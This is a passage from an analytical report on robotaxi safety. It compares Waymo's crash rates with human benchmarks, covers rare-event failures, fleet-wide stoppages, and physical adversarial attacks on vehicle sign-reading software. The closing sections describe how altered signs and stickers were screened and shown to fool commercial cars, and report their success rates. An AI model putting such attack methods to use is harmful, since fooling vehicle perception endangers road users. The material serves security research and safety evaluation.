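Under Waymo's rules, the San Francisco and Tempe deaths should both be among its three serious crashes. If so, the Tempe death is the only crash counted for the Phoenix area, and the count omits a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, a Phoenix suburb. In that crash, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind, and its driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. The federal report on it appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The police may have graded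 the injury as less severe, or Waymo may still have been waiting for their report.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected for 2021 to 2024, human drivers on surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is about double the national rate given earlier, partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash. Over 271 million miles, drivers with that rate would be in about six fatal crashes, while Waymo's cars were in two.

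The difference between two fatal crashes and the six expected of human drivers could be due to chance, because the exact 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes six. Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes could be anywhere from 96 percent lower than the human rate to 20 percent higher. Average human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance about 6 percent of the time. If the ratio held, the interval would exclude the human rate at roughly 400 million miles, with three fatal crashes against nine expected.

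Kalra and Paddock's test required 275 million miles with no deaths. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but there were two deaths, so the cars would have failed the test. Nobody has shown that they caused either death.

### Studies by insurers

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which US car insurers fund, used a different method. They took the federal crash reports from all companies for July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or happened while a human was driving, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars driving with no human driver aboard.

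Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40 percent less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

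Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too few to tell whether the rate there was really higher or lower.

The benchmark for San Francisco depends heavily on where researchers draw the boundary. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and has 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Waymo study, used a figure of 3.98 for San Francisco County alone, before any correction for unreported crashes. The county is probably the fairer comparison, since Waymo drove almost entirely inside it during the IIHS study. Even if Waymo's current benchmark for serious crashes in San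 Francisco were three times too high, the expected total for all five areas would fall only from 58 to about 36, and Waymo's 3 serious crashes would still be 92 percent fewer.

IIHS is not wholly independent of Waymo. The mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo, and two of the study's three authors wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. But the researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and they included every "maybe" to avoid making the cars look safer than they are.

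The reinsurance company Swiss Re has led two studies of liability claims, which have the advantage of not relying on police reports. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the second covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88 and 92 percent. Because there were only two injury claims, the interval for the injury reduction runs from about 71 to 99 percent.

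At least three of the six authors of the first paper worked for Waymo, and IIHS lists Waymo as the publisher of the second. The claims data are a separate kind of evidence, but Waymo helped analyze them.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and cars more than 20 years old. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. The age of the cars makes little difference. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo's reductions in claims were 86 and 90 percent against vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, only slightly smaller than against all vehicles. Excluding drunk drivers probably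 wouldn't change the result much either. If they are involved in 30 percent of serious crashes, the same as their share of deaths, removing those crashes would cut the expected number from 58 to about 41, and Waymo would still have 93 percent fewer. Comparing Waymo with a careful, attentive driver in a new car is harder, and the crash record doesn't show which is safer.

The record also combines many versions of the software, and any release may have changed the risk. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it checks each release separately before deploying it. The second point is true, since the four cities already in the data at the end of 2025 added 92 million miles in the next six months, a third of the current total. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a release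 was no worse than human drivers on that measure, and the fleet now drives that far in about a month. The same test for fatal crashes would take 136 million miles, or about nine months, so a release that was worse only in causing deaths could be replaced before it had driven enough miles for anyone to detect the problem.

Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had occupants. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74 percent. Waymo makes a good argument that empty cars cannot explain most of its result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an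 airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, provided that the empty trips don't add much traffic.

Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to places without snow. During the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, up to October 2023, Waymo's cars did not operate in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand, but the human crash records included crashes in those conditions. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, when human drivers crash more often, adjusting the benchmark for time of day would make Waymo look better, but Waymo cannot do this because the available traffic data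 are annual averages.

### Koopman's case against judging by the average

Koopman also has a more basic objection, which would hold even if every number above were exactly right. He accepts that automated cars should cause no more harm per mile than human drivers, but regards this as one requirement among several. In his thought experiment, automated cars replace all human drivers and annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman doubts that the public would accept this, despite the lower total.

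He calls such patterns risk hot spots. They may involve a vulnerable group, a particular design fault or a broken traffic law, and he includes behavior that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire truck. He would also add a requirement against negligence, which would bar a car from doing things for which a human driver would lose their license. A good score on one requirement could not make up for failing another.

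Koopman is also unimpressed by the argument that other drivers cause most of the crashes. When someone runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, he would ask whether the robotaxi could have seen it coming and stopped. In 72 of the 78 crashes in Understanding AI's review, someone else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Most of those crashes look unavoidable, but a few happened after the Waymo made an unexplained stop or stopped in a bad place. In one of the less clear cases, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near an elementary school at drop-off time after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Its speed was legal, but it was 40 feet from a zone with a limit of 15, and a cautious driver might already have been going slower.

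The current data don't show a shift of risk from passengers to people outside the car, one of the patterns Koopman fears. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injure cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injure motorcyclists. The IIHS figures can't confirm the reduction for cyclists because they include only three such crashes, which puts the rate somewhere between 0.4 and 3.7 times the human rate.

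In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so incidents there cannot affect its published rates.

A difficulty with Koopman's position is that keeping a car off the road for failing one requirement could lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Koopman acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that acceptance will start with saving perhaps not quite as many lives while meeting the other constraints. People who care only about total harm will reject that compromise, but they still have a reason to look for hot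 spots, because developers can often fix the faults they identify and so reduce the total.

He would also judge the transport system by deaths per person instead of deaths per mile, because cheap robotaxis could create more traffic. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 percent before crashes rose overall. Waymo's case is stronger than that for trips that replace human driving. At 18 percent of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have made, may add risk however short it is.

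### Operators that publish no mileage

This evidence applies only to Waymo. Driverless car companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without mileage, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The available crash counts are easy to misread. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. They found 50 for Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023), 10 for Amazon's Zoox and 10 for all remaining companies. About 35 percent of Cruise's reported incidents were that serious, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes, or it may only have had fewer minor ones.

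Understanding AI found five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026 for Zoox and two for May Mobility, which runs small services in several US cities. Some of these crashes happened with a safety driver aboard, and in one of May Mobility's, the driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel. Tesla reported no crashes with injuries in that period and two in July 2025, but it removes nearly all details from its reports, including the description of what happened.

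The largest gap in the road record is in China. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, which would be enough for a useful comparison on serious injuries. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about automated car crashes.

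## Why can a good average record hide failures in unusual situations?

Waymo's crash rates are averages over all the miles its cars drive, and nearly all of those miles are routine. A fleet can keep a low average while failing often in the few unusual ones. Suppose unusual situations make up 0.1 percent of a fleet's miles, and the fleet has one severe failure per 100,000 miles in those situations and one per 100 million miles in ordinary conditions. Its average would be about one severe failure per 50 million miles.

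| Share of miles in unusual situations | Severe failures in ordinary conditions, per 100 million total miles | Severe failures in unusual situations, per 100 million total miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 10 | 11 |

An imaginary self-driving fleet encounters unusual situations in 0.1 percent of its miles, and those miles account for half its risk of serious crashes. If the share rises to 1 percent, the total risk becomes about 5.5 times as high with no change in the software. Measured against the human benchmark in Waymo's cities of 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles, the fleet would go from 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers to 48 percent fewer. A wet winter or a move into a city with more roadworks could cause this.

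A test of ten million miles would include only 10,000 miles in unusual situations, where we would expect 0.1 severe failures. Even a fleet that was ten times more dangerous in those situations would have a one-in-three chance of finishing the test without a severe failure of any kind. By the rule of three, showing that the rate in unusual situations is below one per 100,000 miles requires 300,000 such miles without a severe failure. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles in total to accumulate them.

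How much a developer can learn from the 10,000 unusual miles depends on how varied they are. If there are 100 kinds of unusual situation, each arising once per 100,000 miles, the test will include each kind about 100 times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 million miles, unusual situations still make up 0.1 percent of all miles, but the test will include fewer than 10,000 of the kinds, mostly once each. Fixing every fault found in the test would then remove less than a tenth of the risk from unusual situations.

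Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the distribution of situations on public roads has a heavy tail, meaning that it includes a huge number of rare events whose combined probability is too large to ignore. His examples include road closures for foot races, and students who run across a busy road from their bus a few minutes before class.

### Why learned systems struggle with rare events

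Much of the software in an automated driving system learns from examples. A training program adjusts millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the software's outputs on recorded or simulated driving are mostly right. Rare situations supply few examples. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that common objects can outnumber safety-critical ones in the data by more than a million to one. The usual corrections for unbalanced data can handle ratios of about a thousand to one.

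The "curse of rarity" is their name for a further problem, which is that rare events make the learning itself noisy. At each step of training, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one suggests changing the parameters, and averages the suggestions. The average is called the gradient. Suppose that only a share *p* of the examples is safety-critical, and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They still add random variation. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that

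**variance with all examples ≥ (1 / p) × variance with ordinary examples set to zero**

If one example in 1,000 is critical, the variance is at least 1,000 times larger, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 32 times larger. A batch of 1,000 examples would contain no critical ones 37 percent of the time. If only one example in a million were critical, 99.9 percent of such batches would contain none.

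The variance doubles when critical examples become half as common. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Their proof also assumes that ordinary examples lead to changes as large as those from critical ones, which they say holds best early in training. Later, the software makes only small errors on ordinary examples, so these examples lead to smaller changes and should add less noise.

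Developers can reduce the noise by training mainly on critical examples, but someone has to identify those examples first. Each improvement also makes the next one harder, because a safer system produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Having fewer events also makes the system's safety harder to measure. With four recorded failures, the formula in *Driving to Safety* gives a margin of error equal to 98 percent of the estimated failure rate.

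Systems can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on data collected only on dry days and wet days. It may treat a road that is still damp after rain as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen road is unlike a dry or wet one, so the training gives the system no basis for a response. His team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones.

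A situation can also be new even when everything in it is familiar. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are common in training data.

Koopman proposes having a remote assistant as a safeguard, a person in a control room whom the car can contact for help. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, and he warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

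### The Cruise dragging and the Santa Monica collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her as well, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, which is a sensible response to many minor crashes. It dragged her about 20 feet (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). She survived with serious injuries.

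The first impact with the taxi might have been hard for anyone to avoid. The dragging was a separate failure, caused by the software applying a routine procedure when the only safe action was to stay still. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child, who had minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, a rare combination of ordinary circumstances. Waymo said that, according to its model of an attentive human driver, a person in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

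That comparison starts both drivers at 17 miles per hour, so it shows that the Waymo braked sooner than a person would, but not how a driver already going slower would have fared. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance from any speed below about 15.9 miles per hour, including the nearby school zone's limit of 15, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

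### Floods and roadworks

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It slowed but drove into the water, which swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt, so the event did not raise Waymo's injury rate, although the same error could have killed a passenger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping after the car detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The problem was therefore at least partly in how the car responded to the water, and better detection might not have prevented the accident.

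Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a stopgap, it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company also updated the software but later had to suspend service in Atlanta, where another car drove into a flooded street. In San Francisco that November, several cars instead stopped in flooded streets during heavy rain and blocked them while other drivers went around. A rule that keeps cars out of all standing water will strand some of them, and a looser rule requires a good estimate of the water's depth.

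Freeway roadworks have also caused repeated failures. At least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones in April and May 2026, according to ynet's Israeli news report *איבדו שליטה*. One passenger said his car crossed a line of cones, sped up and drove on for about 20 seconds before leaving the freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognize the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. After that recall, three more cars entered a closed section of US 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass two police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, which contributed to California's freeway ban. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

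These repeated failures support Koopman's warning that retraining may not fix a known fault. He cites Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, which continued after a school district helped the company collect training data. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving, because engineers may struggle to identify which examples would correct a faulty behavior. The recall reports on floods and work zones don't settle whether he is right.

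### When a whole fleet stops

Seven of the 13 cars in the spring work-zone incidents entered closed zones around San Francisco on a single day. Independent failures at a low average rate would rarely cluster like that. Unusual situations often affect many vehicles at once, and because the vehicles share software, they can all fail for the same reason. A fleet that runs around the clock drives 0.1 percent of its annual miles in about nine hours, so one citywide emergency lasting that long could account for a full year of unusual miles in the earlier example.

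San Francisco had such an emergency on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer in the middle of an intersection.

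A backlog can form suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who take one minute per request. If each car needs help once every 100 minutes, eight requests arrive per minute, and the workers keep up easily. Then a power cut makes each moving car need help once every 25 minutes. At first, 32 requests arrive per minute and the workers can answer only 20, so stopped cars accumulate until just 500 are still moving. The other 300 are stopped in the road, each for about 15 minutes per request. A fourfold rise in how often each moving car needs help has increased the number of cars waiting from about eight to 300.

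Waymo added the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. For a single car, asking before crossing is probably the safer choice. The policy would have looked good in a test of one car, or of a small fleet with plenty of remote staff.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the whole fleet at 800 to 1,000, so the larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past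 failures*.

Some robotaxis were also blocking one another. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing this kind of gridlock may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections with less hesitation. That should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could produce a different surge.

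Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had a fleet-wide stoppage in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, with no emergency in the city to trigger it. At least 100 cars stopped in the road that evening, some on elevated expressways. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing the car. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

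The police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, the more likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. Zhu added that the cars should have been able to pull over instead of stopping in lanes with moving traffic.

### Why crash rates barely register a blocked ambulance

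If the 40-minute delay in San Francisco had killed the patient, the death certificate would have listed an illness or injury that began before the ambulance set out. If no vehicles had collided, there would have been no crash to report, and Waymo's rate of fatal crashes would have stayed the same. The KABCO scale grades only people hurt in a crash, and Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. A stopped car also covers no distance, so an hour spent blocking a street adds nothing to the mileage analysts use to calculate crash rates.

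Even if a fleet-wide stoppage caused an injury crash, the average would hardly change. One extra injury crash in 271 million miles would raise Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles by less than 0.004.

Better measures would include how many minutes cars block traffic, how many emergency responses they delay and the largest number of cars stopped at once. California collects some of this data. In a critical article, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) reports that Waymo must tell the state's utilities commission where and for how long its cars stop away from the curb, but redacts these details from the public version. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

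A fair comparison would also need a human benchmark, because human drivers block ambulances too. Waymo argues that the power cut and the dark traffic signals were the main causes of the gridlock that night. Police crash records cannot show how much the robotaxis added to it.

### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu, who also co-wrote *Curse of rarity*, and colleagues draw a different lesson about unusual situations. They argue that testers should check basic driving skills broadly instead of focusing mainly on rare cases. They cite a study as showing that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happen with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand.

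The study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared 2,100 automated-vehicle crashes with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The 90 percent figure probably comes from two of its results. About 5 percent of the automated vehicles' crashes happened in work zones or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and 1.8 percent involved inattention or poor driving, which leaves about 93 percent. Rain evidently counts as ordinary here, since 11 percent of the crashes happened in it.

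Many of these crashes provide little evidence about automated driving systems. Nearly half of the 2,100 involved Level 2 vehicles, in which a human is responsible for the driving. The rest involved Level 4 vehicles, but a human was sometimes driving those too. Based on the percentages Abdel-Aty and Ding report, a human was driving the Level 4 vehicle in about 44 percent of rear-end crashes between Level 4 and human-driven vehicles.

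The mix of Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles also affects the 5 percent figure for disrupted roads, which is well above the 1.3 percent for human-driven vehicles. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that this figure was 7.48 percent higher for Level 2 than for Level 4. If they mean percentage points, the Level 4 figure was only about 1.5 percent, close to the figure for human-driven vehicles.

When nearly all miles are driven in ordinary conditions, we would expect a large share of crashes to happen in those conditions. If disrupted roads account for 5 percent of crashes but only 0.1 percent of miles, driving on them would be about 53 times as dangerous per mile as driving elsewhere. If they account for 1 percent of miles, it would be about five times as dangerous. The study doesn't report miles by condition, so either figure could be right.

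The 90 percent figure is also of little use for judging severe crashes. About 94 percent of the automated vehicles' crashes caused minor injuries or none, and roughly 126 were worse. About 143 crashes happened outside ordinary conditions, as defined above. In principle, all of the worse crashes could be among those 143, and the 90 percent figure would be the same. The imaginary system in the first section has a similar pattern, with most of its failures in ordinary conditions and most of its expected deaths outside them.

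Abdel-Aty and Ding's best-known result needs the same care. They report that, at dawn or dusk, crashes of Level 4 vehicles are 5.25 times as likely as those of human drivers. They compared crashes only with other crashes, so the ratio describes the mix of crashes and cannot give the risk of driving at dawn. In their full data, before they matched crashes by place and time, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5 percent of automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9 percent of human drivers'.

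Liu and colleagues are still right to want broad tests of basic skills, which their proposal includes alongside a search for rare failures. In the example at the start of this section, half the severe failures happened under ordinary conditions, and a developer who tested only unusual situations would miss them.

Part of the disagreement is over what "edge case" means. Koopman defines it as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake by an automated car is an edge case by definition, unless the equipment is defective. A failure on a clear street at noon therefore counts as one, so the 90 percent figure is not evidence against his view that edge cases determine safety. But under this definition no other crash data could be evidence against that view either, and testers need a definition they can use to find unusual situations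 before the car fails in them.

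## What changes when someone chooses the input in order to cause a failure?

A fleet of vehicles encounters unusual situations by chance, so each one accounts for only a small share of its miles. An attacker can search for a situation that makes the system fail and then recreate it as often as they like. The average failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how the system will perform under attack.

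### Two failure rates for the same system

The average failure rate is the share of inputs on which a system fails when the inputs arrive as they naturally occur. If p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, then

**average failure rate = Σ p(x) × fail(x)**

For the worst-case failure rate, an attacker may change each input first:

**worst-case failure rate = Σ p(x) × (highest value of fail among the inputs the attacker can make from x)**

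The worst-case rate depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Someone who can replace a road sign has more inputs to choose from than someone who can only put a sticker on it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the software works inside, while in a black-box attack they can only try inputs and observe the results.

Suppose a sign-reading program fails on one picture in a million. An attacker with a copy of the program can feed it ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong. At 1,000 pictures per second, this takes about 17 minutes on average. If the program always gives the same answer to the same picture, the attacker can now make it fail every time. Its average failure rate is 0.0001 percent, but its failure rate for this attacker is 100 percent. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial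 Example Research*, cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the program failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. (Developers can run the same kind of search on their own software as a test.)

A few attacks can cause most of a system's failures. If a fleet of cars passes 10 million stop signs a day and misreads one in a million, it makes about ten errors a day, scattered across the country. If someone then alters one sign so that the software always misreads it, and 1,000 of the fleet's cars pass that sign each day, the fleet makes about 1,010 errors a day. Nearly all of them happen at one intersection, although the altered sign accounts for 0.01 percent of the fleet's encounters with stop signs.

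A developer has to decide how much weight to give each rate. If *q* is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the overall failure rate is

**(1 − q) × average rate + q × worst-case rate**

Defenses against attack often make a program slightly worse on ordinary inputs, so whether they are worthwhile depends on *q*, how often an attacker is present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example in which a defended image classifier beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, adds that it is usually unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is.

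### Why attacks have no stable frequency

The rate of attacks depends on what people want, how much money and effort an attack takes, and whether they have heard of it. All of these can change within days.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the hood would disable a Waymo or Cruise taxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick*). State regulators were about to decide whether to let the two companies expand in San Francisco. The group announced a "Week of Cone" and told viewers that anyone could join. The technique needed no expertise, and the video spread it to people who would never have discovered it themselves. Cruise said the campaign had little effect on its fleet.

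An attacker's motive may have nothing to do with the product. In June 2025, people burned five Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids (CBS News, *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles after 5 vehicles set ablaze*, 2025). Waymo did not believe that the protests were related to the company (Carrier Management, 2025). The Poisson model cannot describe such events because it assumes that they happen independently at a constant rate. Under that assumption, if a city had five arson attacks in a year, the chance that all five would fall on the same day would be about one in 18 billion.

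A change in the attack rate can affect a safety estimate more than everything else in it. In the invented example in the first section, attacks occurred on one mile in 10 million and accounted for 0.5 of the 1.2 expected deaths per 100 million miles. If a popular video made attacks ten times as common, the total would rise to 5.7 even if the software stayed the same.

An attack is especially easy to copy when every car runs the same program. But an input designed to fool one image classifier sometimes fools a different one too, probably because both have learned similar patterns from similar examples. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a publicly available program and try it on a car whose software they have never seen.

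### Altered road signs

Researchers first fooled image classifiers by making small changes to image files. Some doubted that this would work on physical objects, because a slight change in the viewing angle or size could spoil the effect. From 2017 onwards, other researchers showed that printed stickers and posters could fool sign-reading programs through a camera. Some attacks made the programs miss real signs, and others made them report signs that weren't there.

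Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested adversarial traffic signs on a production car. They worked for the car-technology company Harman and had no access to the car's sign-reading software. They designed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs using their own classifier, used a second classifier to discard those unlikely to transfer to the car's system, and printed a small selection. They then drove the car past these on a test track in Israel's Negev desert, at 30 to 70 kilometers per hour and in varying daylight.

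In tests by Morgulis and colleagues, about 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. They also counted a sign as successful if it made the system freeze for about a minute, which they had not expected. The printed signs had already passed heavy screening, so a typical altered sign would do much worse. But a real attacker could screen signs the same way and would need only one that worked.

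Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the first large measurement of traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. One could read only stop signs, two could read only speed-limit signs and one could read both, giving five functions to attack. They recreated three published methods for hiding signs and used each to design patterns on two publicly available programs. They tested all 30 combinations of method, program and function, driving past each altered sign three times.

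| Year of the attack method | Success on unfamiliar programs in the original paper | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 10% (1 of 10 combinations) |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0% (0 of 10) |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% (2 of 30) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The other 28 never worked. The method with the best published record failed every time, although its inventors had reported success on another commercial car.

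The low average is reassuring if attackers pick a pattern at random and try it on a random car. But an attacker who can rent the vulnerable model and try six patterns will find two that work. In the test, the worst-case success rate was 100 percent for that car's stop-sign function and zero for the other four functions.

Three drives give only a rough estimate of a pattern's success rate, however. Using exact 95 percent confidence intervals, a pattern that succeeds in all three could have a true success rate as low as 29 percent, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 71 percent. Wang and colleagues also drove at only 5 miles per hour, on a rooftop parking lot in sunny weather. They estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one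 model from each of four brands.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs is one reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Those three keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location, however long that takes.

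Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work every time the car might detect it. It makes it easier to invent a sign, because one false detection is enough. Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability *p*. Then

**chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ**

**chance of inventing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time on each must work all ten times, which happens only 35 percent of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once, so a 10 percent success rate on each chance becomes 65 percent over ten. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for the car's memory of signs it had detected, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the published 50 to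 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the program's inner workings.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns and the car that two patterns fooled had it. The test covered only hiding attacks, so it doesn't show how well commercial cars resist false signs, which memory should make more effective.

In all these experiments, the cars had human drivers and the software only helped them read signs. A driver who sees the stop sign can still stop. The results don't show how a driverless taxi would respond.

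### Signs that give orders

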